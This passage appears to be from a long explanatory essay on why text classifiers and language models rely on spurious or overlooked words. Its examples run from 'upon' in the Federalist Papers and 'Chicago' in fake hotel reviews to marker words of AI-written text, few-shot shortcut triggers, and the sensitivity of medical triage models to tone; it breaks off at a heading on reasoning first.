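Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa models on sentences whose labels fitted two rules. In one task, every sentence in the first class contained "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing", and sentences in the second class had neither. A model could get every training example right by looking for "the". The test sentences had one feature without the other, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

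Warstadt and colleagues created 20 tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features, such as the form of the main verb or the presence of an adjective, with each of five surface features, such as sentence length or capital letters. They scored each fine-tuned model from −1, if it consistently followed the surface feature, to 1, if it consistently followed the grammatical feature.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the standard RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at about 30 billion words. In separate tests without a competing rule, most models learned each feature almost perfectly. The main exceptions were two grammatical features that the models with the least pretraining had trouble learning. The main comparison excluded failed cases.

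The 12 smaller-scale models mostly followed the surface features, even though they could recognise the grammatical ones. RoBERTa-base followed the grammar more often, but still chose the surface feature much of the time. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammar, which no other model did without help. The models followed capital letters more often than "the", and most relied little on sentence length.

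Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words began to favour grammar when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and for those pretrained on a million words, even 1% wasn't enough. In a task that paired irregular verbs with capital letters, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such sentences out of 10,000. A few examples can have this much influence partly because the model's error on them is large.

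The results suggest that a model may represent the right feature long before it relies on it. Warstadt and colleagues attribute the change to the amount of pretraining. But RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages that the other models were not, so the amount may not fully explain the change. The study's sentences came from templates and could be absurd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"), and applying its grammatical rules was much simpler than deciding whether a review is favourable. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that a trained model will always rely on the simplest word available.

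### Which of two features does a model learn?

An experiment published in August 2026 extended this kind of contest to 37 features, from the language of a text to whether it contains lies. In one case, the researchers trained a classifier on Spanish texts containing code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y, so the labels could refer to either the language or the presence of code. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English texts containing code, it labelled them by language.

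The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both arrangements, for instance with the code in Spanish and then in English, which made 1,326 contests. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for both fine-tuning and probe activations. Other language models wrote and checked most of the passages.

The researchers then gave each feature a number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths came as close as possible to the result of their contest:

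result(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

The result is the average log-odds in favour of feature A on texts where the two features point to different classes. Chess ratings work similarly. To test this, the researchers calculated the strengths with one pair left out, then used them to predict which feature in that pair the model would favour. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

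Language and the use of digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. The researchers trained one classifier on emotional passages that contained lies and unemotional ones that were true. They then gave it an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, such as one claiming that engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The classifier grouped it with the unemotional true passages, at odds of about 270 to 1.

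For probes, a short calculation explains why one feature wins. Let d_A be the difference in average activations between texts with the two values of feature A, and d_B the same for feature B. In the training data the features always change together, so the classes differ by d_A + d_B, and a simple probe scores texts along that direction. If a test text has feature A's value from the first class and feature B's from the second, it lies (d_A − d_B)/2 away from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is therefore:

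(d_A + d_B) · (d_A − d_B) / 2 = (|d_A|² − |d_B|²) / 2

The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more, even if the developer intended the other one. When a linear probe starts with all weights at zero and the classes are the same size, its first training step already points along d_A + d_B, so gradient starvation isn't needed to explain this result.

The researchers tested whether a feature such as lying is weak only because one false claim affects a small part of a passage. They exaggerated the losing feature, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie. For probes, this moved the log-odds by an average of only 0.22, when a clear win meant a margin of 5 or more. For fine-tuned models, it moved them by 3.7, enough to reverse some close contests. Fine-tuned models also responded more strongly to short inserted marks than the marks' effect on the activations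 would suggest, so the calculation for probes doesn't fully explain fine-tuning.

Telling a fine-tuned model which feature to use made a considerable difference. One instruction, for example, was to judge a passage by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else. In the large majority of cases, fine-tuning with the instruction moved the classifier towards the named feature, though the shift isn't always large enough for that feature to prevail over the others. The classifier even relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. In a model with about 16 times as many parameters, the instruction worked well even for lying. Probes barely changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected its activations.

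The relative strength of two features doesn't always determine which one a model learns. When the researchers trained on confident, happy texts against hesitant, sad ones, the fine-tuned model learned to classify by mood. When they swapped the pairing, so that the confident texts were sad and the hesitant ones happy, it learned to classify by confidence. When the two features were closely matched, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label.

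An AI system carried out most of the work, and the researchers didn't review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, though they put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. In ordinary training data, two features rarely coincide perfectly, so the strengths are a better guide to which shortcut a model might prefer than to how often it will use one.

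### What planted tokens add

In the experiment by Sekhsaria and colleagues, inserted dates controlled almost every prediction. Both gradient starvation and simplicity bias would favour a date, because it is simple, reliable and present in the training texts from the start. They tested models from 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that larger models and longer training didn't remove the effect.

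They also varied the rank of the LoRA fine-tuning, which determines how many added weights the model can adjust. In one test on film reviews, they planted a single token in half of the training examples. A higher rank left accuracy on ordinary reviews about the same but raised it on reviews with the token. The models had therefore learned to judge ordinary reviews, so starvation was not complete, and the extra capacity made them rely more on the token when it was present.

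When the planted tokens made up 10% of the length of each affected text, the effect of rank reversed, and a higher rank generally narrowed the gap between reviews with and without them. Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest that models with more adjustable weights are better at reconciling conflicting evidence. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why more weights widened the gap when there was only one planted token. More capacity evidently doesn't always make a model favour the meaning, and neither theory predicts the reversal.

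### Labels without a definition

In many of these experiments, the labels fitted more than one rule, and the model received no definition to decide between them. A reader who knows the definition can rule out most of the alternatives before seeing any examples. For instance, a reader who knows that "positive" means the writer liked the film won't count the word "performances" as praise, no matter how many favourable reviews contain it.

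*Informativeness and Invariance* argues that knowledge of which words affect the meaning has to come from outside the data. In "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. A reader knows that replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Counting how often each word appears with each label can't reveal this difference.

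Annotators' habits can bias a dataset even though the annotators usually know what the classes mean. Schwartz and Stanovsky would also expect a reader to fall back on general knowledge when a text doesn't make its meaning clear.

People would lose much of their advantage if they had to learn from labels alone. Someone who saw only Spanish code marked X and English prose marked Y couldn't tell which difference mattered, and might well guess the language. Fine-tuned models improved when the researchers told them which feature to use. But the instruction doesn't change the labels, so a model that classifies by language still gets every training example right.

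## Can a word that readers ignore carry real evidence?

Knowing what a class means helps readers only if they can infer from the meaning what to look for. Readers understand what it means for James Madison to have written an essay, but that doesn't help them decide which words in the essay to examine. The same is true of fake reviews and text written by language models. These labels depend on where the text came from rather than what it means, so a classifier may be right to use a word that readers skip.

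*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes between classifiers that emulate people and classifiers that discover something people don't know. Human judgement is the standard for recognising objects in pictures, so a model that appears to beat it has probably picked up quirks of the data. But a model that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime while on bail is judged against the facts, and it may find a pattern that people have missed.

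### "Upon" in the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians generally agree on the author of 62 essays and regard three as joint work by Hamilton and Madison. For the other 12, lists attributed to the two men disagree. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine who wrote those 12 by counting words.

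Hamilton and Madison wrote in much the same style, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively. But Hamilton used "upon" about 3 times per 1,000 words, while Madison used it about once per 6,000. Mosteller and Wallace never found a better single word for telling them apart.

They used Bayes' theorem to turn such counts into odds:

final odds = initial odds × P(count | Hamilton) / P(count | Madison)

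If each man used the word at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the two probabilities. In an essay of 2,000 words, one would expect Hamilton to use "upon" 6 times and Madison a third of a time, which leads to these figures:

| Uses of "upon" | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 71.7% | Madison, about 290 to 1 |
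| 1 | 1.5% | 23.9% | Madison, about 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | Hamilton, about 1.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.44% | Hamilton, about 20 to 1 |

A historian might start out thinking that Hamilton was ten times as likely as Madison to have written an essay. After finding no "upon" in it, the historian would consider Madison about 29 times as likely as Hamilton. The true odds are less extreme, because a writer's rate of using "upon" varies between essays and researchers can only estimate it. The calculation also assumes that one of the two men wrote the whole essay.

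A reader would learn more about an essay's content from "war" than from "upon", but "war" is a poor guide to who wrote the essay. Mosteller and Wallace examined 48 texts by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, including some from outside the Federalist Papers. "War" was absent from 23 of Hamilton's and 15 of Madison's, but it appeared at least ten times per 1,000 words in one of Hamilton's and seven of Madison's. Its frequency depends mainly on the topic. Every topic requires prepositions, articles and conjunctions, and writers can often choose "on" or "upon", or "while" or "whilst", without changing what they say. That choice depends more on habit than on the subject, which is why readers can skip the word and why it can reveal the author.

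To test this, Mosteller and Wallace gave each word a weight based on about half of the texts:

weight = (x_H − x_M) / (R_H² + R_M²)

Here x_H and x_M are the two men's typical rates for the word, and R_H and R_M are the ranges over which those rates varied. A word whose rate changes a lot with the topic has a large range, so it gets a small weight. They kept 20 words and applied the weights to the other half of the texts. Much of Madison's writing in that half came from a long paper on neutral trade, so the test also showed whether the words still told the two men apart when the subject changed.

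The table gives the distance between the two men's average scores, in standard deviations:

| Words | Texts used to set the weights | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| "upon" | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| "innovation", "language", "vigor", "voice" | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| "destruction" | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| All 20 words | 6.9 | 4.5 |

Some decline was likely, since Mosteller and Wallace had chosen the words for their success in the first half. But the words with more meaning lost most of their value, while "upon" lost none. The 20 words together still separated every text by Hamilton from every text by Madison.

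Eleven of the 12 disputed essays scored on Madison's side of the midpoint, though No. 56 was less clear than most. No. 55 fell slightly on Hamilton's side, and this method couldn't settle who wrote it. In their main analysis, which used more words and Bayes' theorem, Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison had written all 12.

### "Chicago" in hotel reviews

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built a collection of reviews of 20 Chicago hotels in which the name "Chicago" is evidence that a review is fake. They took 400 five-star reviews from TripAdvisor and paid online workers a dollar each to write 400 fake ones. The workers had to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a convincing review by a satisfied guest.

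Lai and colleagues later used an enlarged collection of 1,600 reviews, half of them fake. In both studies, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the models were much more accurate than people.

| Judge | Study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | Ott and colleagues | 53.1–61.9% |
| Best linear model | Ott and colleagues | 89.8% |
| People after a short tutorial | Lai and colleagues | about 60% |
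| People with a tutorial and coloured words | Lai and colleagues | about 70% |
| Linear model using single words | Lai and colleagues | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Lai and colleagues | 90.9% |

"Chicago" was the strongest sign of a fake in Ott and colleagues' best model, followed by "my". "Vacation" and "husband" also counted towards "fake", while "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" counted towards "genuine". Lai and colleagues explain that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city because they have no specific places to mention. This fits earlier research, cited by Ott and colleagues, that found liars have trouble inventing spatial detail.

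The instructions, which gave the workers the hotel's name and website, may also have contributed. One fake review mentions "Chicago" three times, twice as part of the hotel's name, while a genuine review of the same hotel calls it just "The James".

Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, trained a linear model on the Chicago hotel reviews and tested it on other sets of reviews. It was 79.9% accurate on hotels in New York, 78.5% on restaurants in Chicago and 55.0% on doctors. A similar model had reached 88.4% on Chicago hotels it had not seen in training. The word "Chicago" can hardly help with hotels in New York, so most of the model's success there must come from other words. Li and colleagues tested the whole model rather than individual words, so the result doesn't show whether "New York" marks a fake review of a New York hotel.

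Hotel employees also wrote fake reviews for the study. When they praised their own hotels, they included plenty of spatial detail, which they had no need to invent. When they criticised a competitor's hotel, the detail was missing again. This supports the explanation that people write vaguely about places they don't know, but it also means that looking for vagueness won't catch every fake.

Fake reviews in Ott and colleagues' collection differ from genuine ones in three ways: the writers were lying, had not stayed at the hotel, and came from a different website. These differences always occur together, so we can't tell from the collection which of them explains why "Chicago" is more common in the fake reviews.

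Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, separated them in an experiment on smartphone reviews. Some phone owners gave their real opinion, while others wrote the opposite of what they thought. People who didn't own the phones also wrote fake reviews, and the researchers collected presumably genuine ones from Amazon. The ranges cover positive and negative reviews:

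| Difference between the fake and genuine reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66–74% |
| Honesty and source | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% |

Much of the accuracy in earlier studies may therefore come from recognising where the reviews were collected. Phone reviews differ from hotel reviews, and a phone owner who lies can still draw on real experience, but these figures still make it risky to treat "Chicago" as a sign of dishonesty. The word may be good evidence only for the much narrower claim that a worker on a particular website imagined a hotel stay.

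### Words that mark AI-written text

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, certain words became much more common in scientific writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) used 379 such words identified in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024). The words fit any research topic and include "delves", "potential" and even "these".

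Holzwarth and colleagues measured how often each word appeared in biomedical papers from 2018 to 2022 and extended the trend to estimate how common it would have been without language models. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. To estimate the share of abstracts written with help from a model, they started from this equation:

q = (1 − β)h + βm

Here q is the share of all abstracts that contain the word, h is the share among unassisted abstracts, m is the share among assisted ones, and β is the share of abstracts that are assisted. Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). For "these", the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

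Sets of marker words gave higher estimates. By December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help somewhere in the text. The method recovered the correct share to within two percentage points in simulations, and its estimates broadly agree with surveys of researchers.

A word that helps estimate how many papers in a large collection were written with a model's help can still be weak evidence about any single paper. If 68% of abstracts had such help, the equation implies that "these" appears in about 58% of them and 33% of the others. Finding the word in an abstract therefore raises the probability that a model helped from 68% to only 79%. Several words together can provide stronger evidence, as they did for the Federalist Papers, although words that tend to occur together add less than independent ones.

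Some readers have learned to use such words. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked people to sort 300 English non-fiction articles into human-written and AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. The group did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the AI-generated articles had been reworded to escape detection. In their written explanations, they relied heavily on particular words but also mentioned subtler features.

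So whether readers ignore a word can depend on their experience. But these readers had to recognise text from 2024 models, and newer models may favour other words. Sorting whole articles is also easier than deciding whether a model edited part of a paper, which is now the more common question in biomedical research.

Holzwarth and colleagues noted in August 2026 that earlier studies had repeatedly found automatic detectors inaccurate on individual texts. Marker words are also becoming harder to interpret, because some people deliberately avoid them while others may have begun to copy them. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger. They expect both to be smaller than the effect of direct editing by models, but say the trend from before 2023 becomes a less certain guide each year.

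Before 2023, marker words were much less common in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were almost as common. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 72% of papers from the first group and 37% from the second. Researchers often report using models to translate their drafts, so a journal that treated marker words as a sign of misconduct would suspect many authors who only wanted help with their English.

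### Readers make mistakes too

Readers can overlook a word that matters, so a model isn't necessarily suspect for using words they ignore. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The overlooked word matters because replacing "Moses" with "Noah" turns a faulty question into a sensible one.

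People also rely on words that don't matter. Ott and colleagues cite research on online dating in which people did no better than chance at spotting deceptive profiles, because they used cues unrelated to deception, such as second-person pronouns. In their own study, the three students agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. One called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were.

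In Lai and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the model's ten most important words highlighted in blue were not significantly better at telling fake reviews from genuine ones than people who saw no highlights. People did significantly better when signs of a fake were in red and signs of a genuine review were in green, but they could have followed the colours without understanding the reasons behind them.

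Interviews in a smaller study by Lai and colleagues suggest that many people would do that. One participant recited "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why the words counted, and made up reasons to help them remember. So if a word makes no sense to readers, that is a reason to investigate it, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong.

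### Informative words and unchanged labels

*Informativeness and Invariance* separates two properties that are easy to confuse. A word is informative if knowing that it is present changes the probability of the label:

P(label | word) ≠ P(label)

The label is invariant to the word if changing the word doesn't change the label. Counting words can show that a word is informative about the label, but not that the label is invariant to it. A word can be informative even when the label is invariant to it. In the paper's example, the opinion in a film review should be invariant to the actors' identities but need not be independent of them, since reviewers may prefer films with certain actors.

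*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to a third factor linked to both the word and the label. For "Spielberg", that factor is the film, which determines both whose name the critic mentions and whether the critic has much to praise.

The same test seems to give the wrong answer for "upon". Replacing "upon" with "on" in one of Hamilton's essays doesn't make Madison its author, so the label is invariant to the word. Yet "upon" is excellent evidence that Hamilton wrote the essay. The test assumes that the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is positive, but an essay's author is fixed before the text is written.

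*Informativeness and Invariance* mentions a version of the test for such cases, which is to imagine a different label and consider whether the text would change. If Madison had written Hamilton's essays on the same subjects, "upon" would have been much rarer. If the same critic had disliked a Spielberg film, his name would probably still have appeared in the review.

| Word and label | Would changing the word change the label? | Would a different label have changed the word's frequency? |
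|---|---|---|
| "upon", Hamilton or Madison | no | yes, from about 3 to 1/6 per 1,000 words |
| "Chicago", fake or genuine | no | probably, if the fake describes an imagined stay |
| "Spielberg", positive or negative | no | hardly, for reviews of the same film |

"Chicago" is the least certain evidence of the three. A writer who had stayed at the hotel might have mentioned the bathroom instead, although adding the city's name to an honest review doesn't make it fake. But if the instructions given to the workers led them to use the name, the same writer might have used it just as often in an honest review written under those instructions.

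### When an ignored word counts as evidence

Whether a classifier may rely on a word that readers ignore depends on what the label means. If the label records how readers understand a text, a word that makes no difference to careful readers shouldn't decide the answer. If it records who wrote the text or how, the word can be evidence, provided that the writer or the way of writing influences the choice of word. The name "henry", which ranked high for the newsgroup on space, is good evidence that someone posted a message in that group but poor evidence that the message is about space.

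The link between the word and the label must also hold where people will use the classifier. Mosteller and Wallace checked this with texts on another subject, and Li and colleagues with reviews from another city and other businesses. *Informativeness and Invariance* argues that word frequencies are more likely to change from one setting to another than basic facts about the words' meaning are. "Delicious" will still express praise even if reviewers start to prefer sushi to pizza.

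"Upon" passes both tests for the disputed essays, though it couldn't distinguish two writers who use it equally often. "Spielberg" fails the first test if the label is the opinion expressed in the review. It could pass if the task were to guess the verdict of an unread review, but only while critics kept liking his films. "Chicago" may pass for invented stays at Chicago hotels, but the evidence doesn't support using it to identify dishonest reviewers in general.

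For marker words, the answer to the second test can change after a classifier is in use, because today's writers can drop "delves" as soon as they learn that it looks suspicious. This can't happen with Hamilton and Madison, whose habits are fixed.

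## Do large language models that classify from instructions still do this?

A developer can tell a large language model that "positive" means the writer liked the film, and ask it to label a review without fine-tuning it first. The model then has the definition that a fine-tuned classifier must infer from its labels, and there is no small training set in which "performances" happens to accompany praise. One would expect this to help, because in the contests between 37 features, just naming the intended feature usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more.

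Superfluous words can still influence the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, a 2025 paper on retraining such models, traces many spurious correlations to pretraining, where a model can learn links that may not hold in the texts it later classifies. A model trained on thousands of admiring articles about Spielberg might lean towards "positive" when a review mentions him, even if it has never seen a labelled review. Developers also often put a few labelled examples in the prompt, and these can contain accidental patterns too. A model may also respond to tone, spelling and layout, even when they are irrelevant to the question.

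### Shortcuts from a few examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models copy shortcuts from the examples in a prompt. They gave each model four labelled examples and asked it to label a new text, without changing the model's weights. They added a trigger, either an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of each example from one class. They then added the same trigger to test texts from the other class.

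The table shows accuracy without the trigger and how many percentage points the trigger lowered it by. OPT is a family of language models that Meta released in 2022.

| Model | Film reviews, no trigger | Word | Sentence | Product reviews, no trigger | Word | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 | 90.1% | −7.8 | −49.8 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 | 89.3% | −3.8 | −58.6 |
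| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 | 89.0% | −5.4 | −49.2 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 | 92.3% | −24.4 | −34.6 |

The trigger did little harm when it appeared only in the examples or only in the test texts, so the models must have learned to link it to a class from the prompt. A single example could be enough, and putting the trigger in one of eight examples lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Imitations of Shakespeare or the Bible also worked as triggers. This matters more in practice because real examples are more likely to share a style than a meaningless sentence.

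Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to such shortcuts. The single-word trigger hurt the largest OPT model most, which supports this, but on product reviews the sentence trigger hurt that model least. The models also hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so they relied heavily on the examples to work out the task. Adding a definition might lead a model to ignore the trigger, but these results can't show whether it would.

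### Seven kinds of shortcut

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a benchmark with seven types of pattern that are harder to spot than a meaningless word at the end of a text. For the simplest, they inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They fine-tuned models on these reviews and tested them twice, once on reviews with the same pattern and once with the pattern reversed. The difference between the two scores indicates how much a model relied on the word.

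Zhou and colleagues did the same with comments labelled by emotion, from neutral to excited. In the last two tests, the models had to predict how a reviewer rated a beer's feel in the mouth, and the researchers attached comments about the beer's aroma or appearance. The table gives the fall in macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed and wrongly assigned texts and gives every class equal weight.

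| What accompanied the label | Texts | BERT | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term "honestly" | emotions | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| Any of 15 terms such as "frankly speaking" | emotions | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 |
| The name of a country rather than a city | emotions | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Formal rather than casual language | emotions | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| The style of Shakespeare rather than Hemingway | emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 |
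| A comment on aroma rather than appearance | beer | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| A good or bad opinion of the aroma | beer | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |

The difference between countries and cities had almost no effect on the two Llama models, but writing style hurt their performance nearly as much as it hurt BERT's. Using a larger model did not prevent this. On Yelp reviews, the word "honestly" lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by about 4 points and that of the 13-billion-parameter version by 56.

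Some of the fall for style may have another cause, because Llama 2 rewrote the texts and Zhou and colleagues concede that it could have changed the correct rating of some middling reviews. More importantly, they fine-tuned every model on the biased texts, a step that classification from instructions leaves out. The benchmark shows that better pretraining doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut in fine-tuning. Testing whether instructions alone are enough requires models that receive no biased examples.

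### Medical advice and the patient's tone

Medical triage provides such a test. It amounts to three yes-or-no classifications: whether patients can look after themselves at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they need a test or referral. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect any of these decisions.

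They used 61 synthetic cancer cases, each pairing a patient summary generated by GPT-4 with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out cases in which the patient's gender was medically relevant. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each message, and the smaller Llama 3 model then read the answers and recorded the three decisions. Since a model can give different answers to the same message, Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes that occurred without any rewriting:

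effect = share of decisions that differ after rewriting − share that differ between two runs on the original

The table shows the effect in percentage points for six of the nine changes, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

| Change to the message | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
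| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but that effect is the hardest to interpret, because a language model did the rewriting and a clinician might reasonably treat a frightened patient differently from a calm one. A simple program inserted the typing errors and extra spaces, which carry no information about the illness, so their effects are easier to interpret. Extra spaces are nearly invisible to a reader, but they can change the tokens the model receives.

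After the messages were rewritten, the models switched their advice from seeking care to self-care more often, by 4.6 points on average. Judged against clinicians' answers, the rate of wrong switches of this kind rose by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy on the messages did not change, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. When the models diagnosed 1,333 exam and dermatology cases rewritten in this way, their accuracy fell by about 7 points.

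The clinicians in this study gave reference answers for some of the original messages but never judged the rewritten ones, so the study couldn't show whether the same changes would have swayed them too.

### Comparing the models with clinicians

The same group addressed this in two later comparisons. In the first, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models made the three triage decisions. No student saw two versions of the same case. The researchers used mutual information to measure how well the decision on the original text predicts the decision on the rewritten one. They concluded that gender and style affected the models more than the students.

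That measure puts the models at a disadvantage because it also depends on how varied the decisions are. Suppose a model recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never reverses a decision. Its mutual information is only 0.14 bits because its decisions barely vary. A student who recommends self-care half the time and reverses one decision in five, equally often in each direction, gets 0.28 bits and so appears more stable. The models in the study recommended self-care very rarely, so their low scores don't prove that they were less consistent.

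The students were affected more than the models when a language model had turned the case into a conversation and then summarised it. They recommended self-care over 30% more often after reading the summaries. This need not be a mistake, since the summaries may have left out or played down symptoms.

The second comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), used a more direct measure. It collected decisions from five models and ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, and took the physicians' majority decision on the original text as correct. The rewrites were mild. One changed "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze?" in a Reddit post to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?"

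On the original texts, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians were 90.5% accurate. Rewriting them in more colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. To exclude rewrites that had changed the medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across changes of tone and gender.

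| Who decided | Self-care | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' row is less impressive than it looks, because the selection excluded every case in which the majority decided differently on the two versions. The rest of the table still shows that some models often changed their decisions on the selected cases after a rewrite. MedGemma, a medical model, was among the most stable, but it was the least accurate on the original texts (74.2%), so stability alone does not indicate good judgement.

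The two triage studies seem to disagree about the direction of the errors. The earlier one, *The Medium is the Message*, emphasises advice that wrongly withholds care, while *Sense and Sensitivity* finds that rewriting often made the models recommend even more unnecessary care. The earlier study's measure of reduced care leaves out changes towards more care, so it can't show which direction was more common.

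### Rewording the question or adding to the text

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials. They then asked about a treatment in opposite ways, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Because the trials were the same, the models should have reached the same conclusion about what they had found.

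The models' conclusions agreed for 72.0% of these pairs. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. All eight models agreed with themselves less often when the framing changed, but by only about 4 points on average. Most of the disagreement occurred even when the wording stayed the same, so a study of superfluous words needs repeated runs on the original text. The effect of framing grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view.

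*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports larger effects from adding text to medical cases. Repeating evidence, paraphrasing it or inserting irrelevant text changed the outcome in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of addition. An outcome also counted as changed if the model gave a diagnosis in only one of the two runs. Some of these changes may be the ordinary variation between runs that Yun and colleagues measured.

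*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) gives an example closer to everyday text classification. Four models correctly labelled a tweet as favourable to vaccines, but all four got it wrong after the researchers inserted a claim about how well vaccines work. The claim is less clearly superfluous than an extra space, since a reader who took it for part of the tweet might also hesitate.

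Researchers in this area often have difficulty deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. A program that compares sentences can rate "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar, though they mean the opposite. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore kept a rewritten question only if a natural language inference model found that each version followed from the other. A language model and a clinician provided further checks. Across 16 openly available models, those specialised in medicine were not consistently better than general ones at keeping the same answer when a question was reworded. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, so developers can't rely on confidence to identify answers that depend on the wording.

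### Does it help to reason first?

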